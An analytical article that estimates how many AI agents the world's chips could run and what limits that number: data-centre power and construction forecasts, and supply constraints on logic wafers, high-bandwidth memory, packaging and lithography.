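Longer-range estimates depend heavily on how much compute each token is assumed to need. For a model trained in 2030, calculations from 2024 ranged from about 8,000 workers, if compute per token rose in proportion to the size of the training run, to about 6 billion, if it stayed flat. The flat assumption has been much closer so far, giving about 8 million workers for 2025, half of the 16 million above. The calculations also underestimated the size of training runs, projecting 2.4 × 10^26 operations for 2025, about half of the roughly 5 × 10^26 that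 Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, also assumes roughly flat costs. It predicts AI that can do any remote job by 2027, and enough chips to run many millions of such workers, perhaps 100 million. The number of chips appears to be roughly on track, given Epoch AI's estimate of 33 million to 171 million agents. But AI cannot yet do every remote job, since even the best agents still fail at many ordinary office tasks.

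Another problem with estimates based on training chips is that a developer can rent more chips. If a company's agents earned more than the rent on the chips they used, it could keep outbidding other cloud customers until its agents ran on much of the world's hardware. One company's training chips therefore give a sensible lower limit on the size of an AI workforce, and the world total, which Li and Bye use, gives a better upper limit.

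Dean's forecast is easier to check because it has figures for each year. Published in April 2025, it put the world's stock of AI chips at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million. If that stock grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the rate Li found for computing power over a recent one-year period, it would reach about 39 million by the end of the year. Dean also expected the leading AI company to have about 9% of the world's compute in late 2025, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million.

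The figure for 2027 looks plausible too. Dean counts a B200, which is closely related to the GB300, as 2.5 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 33 million GB300s would amount to about 80 million H100-equivalents. Dean expected the industry to make 96 million H100-equivalents over the same three years.

Dean forecasts that the leading company will run 300,000 AI researchers at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, and 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year, using 6% of its compute. People think at about 8 tokens per second, so the agents would generate as many tokens as about 8 million people at first and 31 million later. In the scenario, the agents are superhuman programmers at the beginning of 2027 and superintelligent by the end of it. The chips for such a workforce will probably exist on time, but the forecast of what the agents can do is much less certain, and accurate chip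 numbers are not evidence for it.

### From hours to output

Even an accurate count of hours doesn't measure how much work gets done, partly because AI agents and people work at different speeds. NVIDIA mentions targets of 20 and 60 tokens per second for each agent in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, about two to seven times as fast as a person thinks. If tokens were all that mattered, the estimate of 140 million to 700 million workers would be too low.

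METR's tasks suggest that it could just as easily be an overestimate. An agent writing nonstop produces 72,000 tokens an hour at the lower target and 216,000 at the higher one. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, so each hour of agent time would yield 0.07 to 2.2 hours of human work. Applying these ratios to the frontier range gives 10 million to 1.5 billion workers. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task, but agents spend part of every hour waiting for their tools.

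Companies will also use many of the chips for things other than running agents. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they conservatively assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If only that share ran agents, the frontier range would fall to the hours of between 28 million and 140 million workers. At 44%, the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's inference in 2025, the range would be about 60 million to 310 million.

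Dean expects something close to the lower share. In the forecast for the last quarter of 2027, the leading company spends 20% of its compute on training runs, 22% on generating training data and 35% on research experiments. Only 13% goes to customers and 6% to the company's own AI researchers, and the rest goes to monitoring. Dean expects the researchers' share to go no higher because by then the company would have plenty of researchers and too little compute for their experiments. If that is right, an AI company will stop adding AI researchers long before it runs out of chips for them.

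If these agents could do 40% of the work of America's 100 million knowledge workers, that work would occupy the equivalent of 40 million people, far fewer than even the low frontier estimate of 140 million. The other agents would have to work in other countries, or do things that nobody pays for today because human labour costs too much. There is probably a lot of such work, since people use much more of most things when the price falls. But Li and Bye take seriously the possibility that the supply of agents will exceed demand.

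Errors reduce the useful total further, by an amount that depends on why agents fail. If failures were random, an agent that succeeded 40% of the time would need 2.5 attempts per success on average, so 140 million AI workers would produce as much as 56 million reliable ones. But many failures aren't random. A model that cannot transcribe music will fail however often it tries, so extra chips won't help.

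Someone also has to check the agents' work for failures. If a person spent 15 minutes checking every eight hours of agent work, one full-time reviewer could cover 32 agent workdays per day. Checking the work of 140 million to 700 million AI workers would then take about 4 million to 22 million people. The 15 minutes is a guess, and it may be far too high for work that is easy to test, such as some programming. Other agents can do part of the checking, but copies of one model may well overlook the same mistakes.

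All of this assumes that companies can divide work among any number of agents. That is roughly true of much ordinary work. If a firm needs to send reminders to 10,000 customers, 10,000 agents can each write one. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced no more than one team would have.

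Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory's production line more efficient. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Much AI research has the same structure. Training runs and experiments include steps that depend on the results of earlier steps, and more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment.

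Coordination is a separate problem. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating effort, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Agents built on the same model also tend to share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work. If that technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the extra researchers are fully useful. If it improves more slowly, progress may still accelerate, but less quickly. If it improves even more slowly, automating research might raise the rate of progress once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

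AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies don't need years of education and can share code and experiment logs directly. Developers may also learn to make them think less alike. Trammell accepts this and expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. Trammell's only objection is that the number would still be finite, while standard economic models treat it as unlimited.

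Nobody has measured how many AI agents can work on the same problem before they begin to duplicate one another's work. Trammell proposes testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording when duplication begins. Until someone does this, the counts in this section are a better guide to how much customer service, bookkeeping or translation AI could do than to how much research it could do.

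When each step of a research project has to wait for the one before, a few fast agents may be worth more than many slow ones, even though the chips then produce far fewer tokens in total. Dean expects AI companies to start shifting towards fewer, faster agents on the same hardware in 2028.

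## How much power and how many sites would they need?

By a rough calculation, one agent running a frontier model uses about a kilowatt of data-centre power, a little less than an average American home does. A hundred million such agents would need around 100 GW, which is close to the capacity of all the world's data centres at the end of 2025. The same number of agents running a cheap, efficient model would need only about 4 GW.

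### From agents to gigawatts

The calculation has three inputs:

site power = number of agents ÷ agents per chip × site power per chip

These figures assume Nvidia's GB300 chip. The efficient model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the 57.5 agents per chip from the last section's benchmark. The figure for frontier models is 2.5 agents per chip, roughly the middle of the 1 to 5 range implied by Li and Bye's estimate. Site power is 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network, cooling and electrical losses. The first table also assumes that every chip runs agents all the time.

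| Agents running at once | Frontier model | Efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 GW (4 million chips) | 0.4 GW (170,000 chips) |
| 100 million | 100 GW (40 million chips) | 4 GW (1.7 million chips) |
| 1 billion | 1,000 GW (400 million chips) | 43 GW (17 million chips) |

A billion frontier agents would need 1,000 GW of power, or a thousand campuses of one gigawatt each. That is about twice the roughly 500 GW that Epoch AI gives for the whole US power supply.

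An agent running nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees. Frontier agents would therefore need about 24 GW to match the hours of 100 million employees, or 100 GW if they all worked only during the same office hours.

The estimate of 2.5 kilowatts per chip draws on two sources. A SemiAnalysis benchmark of Kimi K2 models on the slightly older GB200 measured 8,980 tokens per second per chip and 4.8 million per megawatt, which implies 1.87 kilowatts per chip. That seems to cover the chip and its share of the rack. To convert the power of computing equipment into that of a whole site, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Applying those multipliers gives 2.2 to 2.6 kilowatts per chip. If the 1.87 kilowatts already includes cooling, 2.5 is about a third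 too high.

OpenAI's compute provides a check on the power needed per GB300. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 GW of compute at the end of 2025, or about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. That is 1.09 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 2.7 kilowatts per GB300 if a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. This result should be slightly high, because OpenAI also uses older chips that need more power for the same computing. Two things weaken the check. Epoch AI used OpenAI's power disclosures to estimate the number of chips, so the two figures aren't independent. The estimate also has a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 2.2 to 3.8 kilowatts per GB300.

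The assumed number of agents per chip and the share of chips that run agents both matter much more than power per chip. The next table varies both for 100 million agents, using the last section's shares of 44% (OpenAI's inference share in 2025) and 20% (Li and Bye's assumption).

| Agents per chip | All chips run agents | 44% run agents | 20% run agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frontier, low) | 250 GW | 570 GW | 1,250 GW |
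| 2.5 (frontier, middle) | 100 GW | 230 GW | 500 GW |
| 5 (frontier, high) | 50 GW | 110 GW | 250 GW |
| 57.5 (efficient) | 4 GW | 10 GW | 22 GW |

The number of agents a chip can serve also depends on how fast each agent has to run. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2 models on the GB200, raising the speed of each session from 64 to 103 tokens per second cut the chip's total output from 8,980 to 1,545 tokens per second. The chip could then serve only about a ninth as many sessions. A company that wanted its agents to work 60% faster would therefore need roughly nine times the power, at least in this range of speeds.

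Artificial Analysis's benchmark of agents per megawatt counts only the power used by the AI chips and their memory, and it simulates the agents' tools. Applying that figure to a site's total power would therefore leave no power for cooling or CPUs.

Goldman Sachs assumes that Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will use 3 kilowatts per chip package, or 3.6 kilowatts after applying a site multiplier of 1.2. Each package should also run more agents, so the power per agent will probably fall even as the power per chip rises.

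### What a one-gigawatt campus looks like

A one-gigawatt campus can power about 400,000 GB300s at 2.5 kilowatts each, in about 5,600 racks. If used only for agents, the campus could run about 1 million frontier agents or 23 million efficient ones.

A few sites have already reached this size. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking lists each site's IT power, which is the power of its computing equipment, excluding cooling.

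| Site | IT power in November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (for OpenAI) | 824 MW | |

With Epoch AI's usual multipliers, all three would draw more than 1.1 GW at full load, and Colossus 2 might draw more than New Carlisle. Epoch AI bases these estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is the largest site in the dataset by planned size, at 2,263 MW in 2028. The dataset covers about 44% of the world's AI compute, so it could be missing some large sites, though probably not many in the United States.

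Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one site has doubled every 10 months, and the record for computing power every 7 months. Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 40% a year.

**Land and buildings.** Stargate Abilene has 875 acres for a planned 1.2 GW, or about 730 acres (3 square kilometres) per gigawatt. A hundred one-gigawatt campuses at that density would cover only about 300 square kilometres, so land itself is not much of a limit. The developer Crusoe planned seven buildings for its Goodnight campus in Texas, then cut the plan to as few as three or four.

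**Water use** depends almost entirely on the cooling system. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a site that got rid of a full gigawatt by evaporation would lose about 36 million litres a day. That would be about 3.5 billion gallons a year, a fifth of the 17.4 billion that Epoch AI says all US data centres used directly in 2023. It would still be tiny next to the 100 billion gallons or so that American agriculture uses each day. A site with air-cooled chillers evaporates far less. The difference matters a great deal in dry places. 赵 reports in *高盛警告：AI能源需求相当于"再造一个日本"* that Goldman Sachs considers water in West Texas harder to obtain than extra power, and more expensive.

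The campus would need transformers, generators and other electrical equipment. Its 400,000 chips would also need about 110 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or roughly 280 gigabytes each.

**Workers.** *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that each megawatt of data centre takes 5 person-years of skilled work, including about 1,800 hours from electricians. One gigawatt would then take 5,000 person-years, or 2,500 people working for two years. At the same rate, Abilene's 1.2 GW would take 3,000 people over two years, which fits the roughly 3,000 workers on the site in July 2025. New power plants for the campus would need another 6,000 person-years per gigawatt, more than the data centre itself.

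At these rates, 100 campuses and their power plants would take 1.1 million person-years to build. In CSIS's highest scenario, the United States alone would be short of about 140,000 skilled tradespeople by 2030. An apprenticeship takes four or five years, so most people who start training now will qualify too late to help build the sites that companies plan to open before 2030.

Published figures for how long a data centre takes to complete range from four months to more than eight years, mainly because they count from different starting points. SpaceX's first Colossus site reportedly took 122 days, but that was exceptional. The Abilene site needs about two years to reach 1.2 GW. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity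 Outlook* (2026) includes the work before construction and gives 5.3 years for the four largest cloud companies and 8.4 years for everyone else. Most of the difference between those two groups arises before construction starts.

### What exists and what companies may build

Goldman Sachs publishes several forecasts that don't all count the same thing. The broadest, from November 2, 2026, puts the world's data centres at about 103 GW at the end of 2025 and 273 GW in 2030, with 25 GW added in 2026 and 32 GW in 2027, according to 中金在线's *海外研选* (2026). The United States would have 152 GW in 2030.

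These totals include data centres that do no AI work. BloombergNEF expects AI to account for more than half of US capacity. If AI used half of the 273 GW and 44% of that ran agents, agents would have about 60 GW. At current efficiency, that could run 60 million frontier agents or 1.4 billion efficient ones. Better chips should raise both numbers by 2030, but larger models could cancel some of the gain.

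SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic about 2027. Its report *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add about 50 GW that year. SemiAnalysis counts 60 GW under construction, including more than 24 GW at 40 campuses that are due in 2027, most of them more than half finished. The investor Brad Gerstner has guessed that only about 25 GW will be built in 2027. If the count for those 40 campuses is right, his guess leaves almost no capacity for the several hundred other sites that SemiAnalysis tracks.

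The gap between SemiAnalysis's 50 GW and Goldman's 32 GW may be larger than it looks, because SemiAnalysis seems to use a narrower definition of capacity, perhaps IT power alone. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues equate 50 GW with all the data-centre capacity the world had built up to 2024, whereas Goldman's total was about twice that only a year later. If SemiAnalysis does count only IT power, its 50 GW would be 60 to 70 GW of site power. The firm says its forecast already allows for delays, but it sells the underlying data to investors, and outsiders can't easily check how much it allows for them.

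Forecasts of US data centre growth in 2027 are closer together. 金融界's *高盛：数据中心到2027年增长前景基本不变* (2026) reports that in early October Goldman expected 64 GW at the end of 2026 and 90 GW at the end of 2027, an increase of 26 GW. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026) describes a forecast of roughly 37 GW by the data firm IIR Energy, but projects making up about 20 GW of that had not begun clearing land by early August. A typical project takes 18 months from the start of clearing, so another data firm, SynMax, expects completions only in the low 20s of GW.

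Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports an estimate from a Goldman note of November 24 that another 52 GW could come online in the United States in 2028. Added to the 90 GW, this would give 142 GW by the end of that year. But in a report three weeks earlier, Goldman forecast that the entire world would add only 35 GW in 2028.

The most likely explanation is that the 52 GW is the capacity developers have scheduled. 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026) notes that construction has not started on about half of it. The earlier report relies on project data from 451 Research, part of S&P Global, which has strict criteria for including projects. In May, Goldman Sachs expected only about half of the capacity scheduled over the following two years to open on time. Applying that share to 2028 would reduce 52 GW to 26 GW, which would fit much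 better with the worldwide figure of 35 GW.

BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW in the United States in 2030, while Goldman forecasts 152 GW. BloombergNEF starts from announced projects and applies past completion rates, which its analyst told Latitude Media could be "too generous". Goldman adds an allowance for projects that haven't been announced yet. That allowance was the main reason Goldman nearly tripled its forecast of US additions in 2030, so much of the disagreement is about unannounced projects.

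S&P Global, like Goldman, projects about 152 GW for the United States in 2030, but their agreement adds little support because Goldman uses data from the same research group. S&P Global (2026) also projects that data centres will need 183 GW of grid power, a broader measure that includes cooling, lighting and cryptocurrency mining.

Data centres usually use less power than their capacity, because they rarely run at full load. 赵 reports Goldman's forecast that US data centres will use 108 GW in 2030. At the 70% utilisation Goldman assumed in May, that would take about 154 GW of capacity, which is more than BloombergNEF's 118 GW.

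| Forecast | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | World, added in 2027, probably IT power | about 50 GW |
| Goldman, in 中金在线 | World, added in 2027 | 32 GW |
| Goldman, in 金融界 | US, added in 2027 | 26 GW |
| Goldman, in Business Standard | US, apparently scheduled for 2028 | 52 GW |
| BloombergNEF | US, total in 2030, from announced projects | 118 GW |
| Goldman, in 中金在线 | US, total in 2030, with unannounced projects | 152 GW |
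| S&P Global | US, grid power needed in 2030 | 183 GW |
| Goldman, in 赵 | US, power used in 2030 | 108 GW |

### Do these forecasts understate demand?

Most of these forecasts start from developers' planned projects. Some people argue that this misses the largest possible source of demand, and that a forecast should start from the amount of work AI might do. If AI worked the hours of 1 billion full-time employees, with frontier agents busy around the clock, it would need about 240 GW, nearly as much as Goldman expects all the world's data centres to have in 2030. If only 44% of the chips ran agents, it would need about 540 GW.

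Prices give a second, rough estimate of energy use. Suppose a day's work takes 10 million tokens, most of them cached, at an average of $1 per million, for a total of $10. If 60% of that price covers the cost of running the model, 12% of that cost is electricity, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the day's work uses 12 kilowatt-hours. The earlier formula gives 8 kilowatt-hours for eight hours of agent time. But if the work took 140 million tokens at $5 per million, the estimate would be 840 kilowatt-hours, 70 times as much. Nobody has good data on how many tokens most kinds of work need, so such calculations can support almost any conclusion about energy use.

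Forecasters have been raising their estimates. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 figure by 52% in about seven months, and S&P Global raised its own from 117 GW to 183 GW in less than a year. Vacancy rates in the main US data-centre markets have fallen to between 1% and 2%, according to 赵, which suggests that customers want more space than they can get. Researchers at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, cited by Quartz, found that agents use orders of magnitude more energy than a model giving a single answer.

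The Korean result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent's session may replace hours of human work while a single answer may replace only a minute. Energy per finished task is the more useful comparison. Better hardware and smaller models also reduce that figure. In the first table, moving work from a frontier model to an efficient one cuts it 23-fold. Goldman's analysts counter that as computing has become cheaper, its use has so far grown enough to outweigh the savings. That may continue for some time, but not necessarily for every kind of work.

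Plans can also overstate what companies will build. SemiAnalysis says that US projects waiting for grid connections now total more than a terawatt, and that the vast majority are highly speculative. Developers often apply for connections in several regions for one data centre, then build only at the best site. BloombergNEF's upward revision came mostly from a longer list of announced projects, and more than half of the 100 largest projects belong to companies that have never built a data centre.

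A construction forecast can be right even if demand is far higher, because permits, equipment and power limit what companies can build. BloombergNEF also has a scenario based on expected sales of AI chips. Without other limits, those chips would lead to 207 GW of new US capacity between 2023 and 2033, which is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects developers to build. It attributes the gap to energy constraints, but says the gap could also close in other ways, for instance if companies replaced old chips sooner, installed more chips abroad or bought fewer. The gap is large, but far smaller than the tenfold or greater differences that come from guessing how much work AI will do.

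A similar mismatch may appear much sooner. The last section's count of agents through 2027 implied about 33 million GB300s, which would need roughly 83 GW of site power. Goldman expects the world to add only 57 GW of data centre capacity of all kinds across 2026 and 2027. On those numbers, some chips would sit unused until more data centres were built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the world to add 50 GW in 2027 alone, which may be enough to house all the chips. In that case, they think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

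## Can chips and memory be made fast enough?

The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and chipmakers probably can't keep that up much longer. Part of the growth came from AI companies taking factory capacity that used to supply makers of phones, PCs and other products. For some components, hardly any of that capacity is left to take. From about 2028, growth will have to come mostly from new factories and better chips.

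### From the lithography machine to the rack

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Lithography machines print circuits on it with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, puts ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030.

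Chip factories use these machines to make logic wafers, which they cut into processors. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Its only competitors at this level are Samsung and Intel. The industry labels each manufacturing generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and most current AI chips are made with 3 to 5 nanometre processes.

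To expand, TSMC has to build a cleanroom, a nearly dust-free hall, before it can install machines. In March 2026, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast that a lack of cleanroom space would keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years, and that TSMC would run its 3-nanometre lines at more than 100% of their rated output in the second half of 2026.

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. It takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the newest type, HBM4, to take up nearly four times as much. Making more HBM therefore leaves much less memory for everything else, unless the manufacturers build more factories.

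The next step, packaging, joins the processor to its memory. One stack of HBM needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, which is too many for a circuit board, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. TSMC instead places the processor and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. It calls this method CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, and controls nearly all of the capacity. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, and its machines take six to eight months to arrive.

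Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build the chips into servers and racks. These firms are Taiwanese too, but they have factories in Mexico and the United States. Rack assembly doesn't need a chip factory's cleanrooms, so it should be easier to expand than the earlier steps.

Producing an AI chip takes months even when every factory has spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipment.

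### Which components ran short

According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of packaging and of HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging at 80% to 85% after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025.

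A company can get more of a component by outbidding other buyers or by waiting for new factories. In 2025 AI companies could still outbid phone and PC makers for logic wafers. Hardly anyone else was buying HBM or advanced packaging, so more of those had to come from new production lines or, for HBM, from lines converted from making ordinary DRAM.

Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM was the scarcest later in 2025. By then, US export controls had largely closed the Chinese market for HBM, which freed some supply, but the four American designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of the year. HBM is also the largest part of a chip's cost. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14%. Total spending on components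 rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200.

Logic chips also became scarce in 2026, because the main AI chip families all moved to 3-nanometre wafers at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The 12% figure is lower because it covers an earlier year and includes 4- and 5-nanometre wafers. Chiam and colleagues' estimates also count ordinary processors and network chips for AI servers.

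### Running out of share

The 3.3-fold growth rate comes from a trend that Epoch AI fitted to quarterly sales of AI chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It is higher than the 2.5-fold growth since 2024 because the trend includes 2023, when sales rose roughly sixfold. Some suppliers are still growing much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

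Growth in computing power has three sources:

growth in computing power = growth in total wafers × growth in AI's share × growth in computing power per wafer

Suppose AI companies needed 2.5 times as many advanced logic wafers and 2.5 times as much HBM each year, and could get them only by taking a larger share of production. Starting from 12% of the wafers, they would be using all of them after about two years and four months. Starting from 90% of HBM, they would be using all of it after six weeks.

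In practice, all three sources contribute. The next table uses Chiam and colleagues' shares for 3-nanometre wafers. It assumes that TSMC makes 30% more of these wafers each year and that AI uses all of them from 2028. The 30% is only an illustration.

| Year | AI's share | Growth in AI's wafers | Gain per wafer needed for 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% to 86% | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold |
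| 2028 | 86% to 100% | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 2029 | stays at 100% | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |

A 1.9-fold gain per wafer every year would be very fast. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, but it contains two processor dies, each about as large as the H100's single die, so the gain per wafer was only about 1.25-fold over roughly two years. Rubin should bring a larger gain because it also moves to a 3-nanometre process, but a chipmaker can't change to a new process every year.

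The table is too pessimistic in one respect. AI companies will also move to 2-nanometre wafers, where they can again outbid phone makers, and they may give more work to Samsung and Intel. This would delay the problem by a few years at most, since the same limit applies to AI's share of all advanced wafers.

Memory makers can produce more HBM by switching wafers from ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell by 25%, this would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the HBM that AI needs in 2026. But HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity for the same amount of memory, so those wafers would yield only about 27% more HBM. Ordinary DRAM has also become so expensive that makers earn at least as much from it as from HBM, so AI companies will probably have to pay more to persuade them to switch.

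Lithography sets a more distant limit. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 EUV machines, presumably working for a year, and that about 700 machines will exist by 2030. If all of them made only AI chips, the industry could produce 200 GW of chips a year. Sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and computing power per watt has improved by 40% a year at the largest sites. If both trends continue and the industry produces 50 GW of chips in 2027, the chips sold in 2030 would need about 290 GW, well over the limit. If it produces 25 GW in 2027, sales would pass the limit in 2031. Both results depend on Patel's rough figure for machines per gigawatt, which could change with each generation of chips.

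### New packaging and memory plants

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the figures below are outside estimates. Those up to 2025 are the midpoints of ranges that Epoch AI used. The 2026 and 2028 figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), and the 2027 figure comes from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth since the previous row |
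|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 14,500 | |
| End of 2024 | 37,500 | 2.6-fold |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | 1.9-fold |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3-fold |

Packaging capacity keeps rising, but more slowly each year. This may be partly deliberate, since, as Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC has no reason to build packaging plants for processors it cannot make. In March they thought the packaging shortage was easing. That seems to have been premature, because TSMC's chief executive still called capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price increase (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Chip designers have some alternatives to TSMC. Amkor and ASE have done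 this packaging for them before, and Google and Amazon have begun to use a rival method from Intel.

Memory makers are expanding too. SK Hynix plans to spend 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three South Korean sites over the coming decades. It has brought the schedule for its Yongin site forward by 12 years but still doesn't expect to meet demand (Wang, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*, 2026). It thinks the shortage will peak in 2027 and could last through 2030 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*, 2026).

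SK Hynix profits from the shortage, so its forecast deserves some suspicion, but its customers seem to believe it. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for the lithography machines.

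SK Hynix clearly has the money to expand faster. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 83 trillion won, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. But cleanrooms take time to build, and memory makers are careful because their industry has a history of building too much during shortages and then losing money when the new plants open. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors who fear a repeat, and *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) describes the same concern about Samsung. A glut would help anyone who wants to run a large AI workforce by making memory cheap and plentiful, but the fear of one has the opposite effect because it discourages memory makers from building.

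### Will chips or data centres run out first?

Whether chip and memory production can keep up in 2027 depends on how much data centre capacity is built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 50 GW, while Goldman expects 32 GW.

One way to estimate the supply of chips is to count wafers. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a newsletter article that also draws on Patel, gives about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers for each gigawatt of Rubin chips. Filling 50 GW would take 2.75 million 3-nanometre wafers, and TSMC probably makes far fewer. In Chiam and colleagues' model, smartphones use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. Smartphones are the largest use after AI, so they presumably account for at least half of the roughly 40% that AI doesn't use. That would put total output in 2026 between 1.1 million and 2.2 million wafers. If AI took 86% of the same output in 2027,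 it would have enough for 17 to 34 GW. TSMC's new capacity and chips made on older processes would add to this.

The figure is higher when based on memory. Li and Bye's estimate of the number of agents through 2027 implies that the chips produced over three years would need about 83 GW of site power. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, chips produced in 2027 would account for about 53 GW of that.

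So there should be roughly enough chips for the data centres Goldman expects, and perhaps too many. If Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are right about construction, chips could easily be the tighter limit. Investors seem more worried about construction. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between mid-2026 and late October, which Ganglani attributes partly to fears that slow data centre construction will hold back spending on AI. The case for a chip shortage is stronger for 2028, when AI companies will have few 3-nanometre wafers left to take from other buyers.

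### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes AI chips as "manufactured almost entirely by a single company in Taiwan", TSMC. An earthquake, a blockade or a war there could interrupt nearly all production at once. TSMC also has factories in Arizona, but some of their wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

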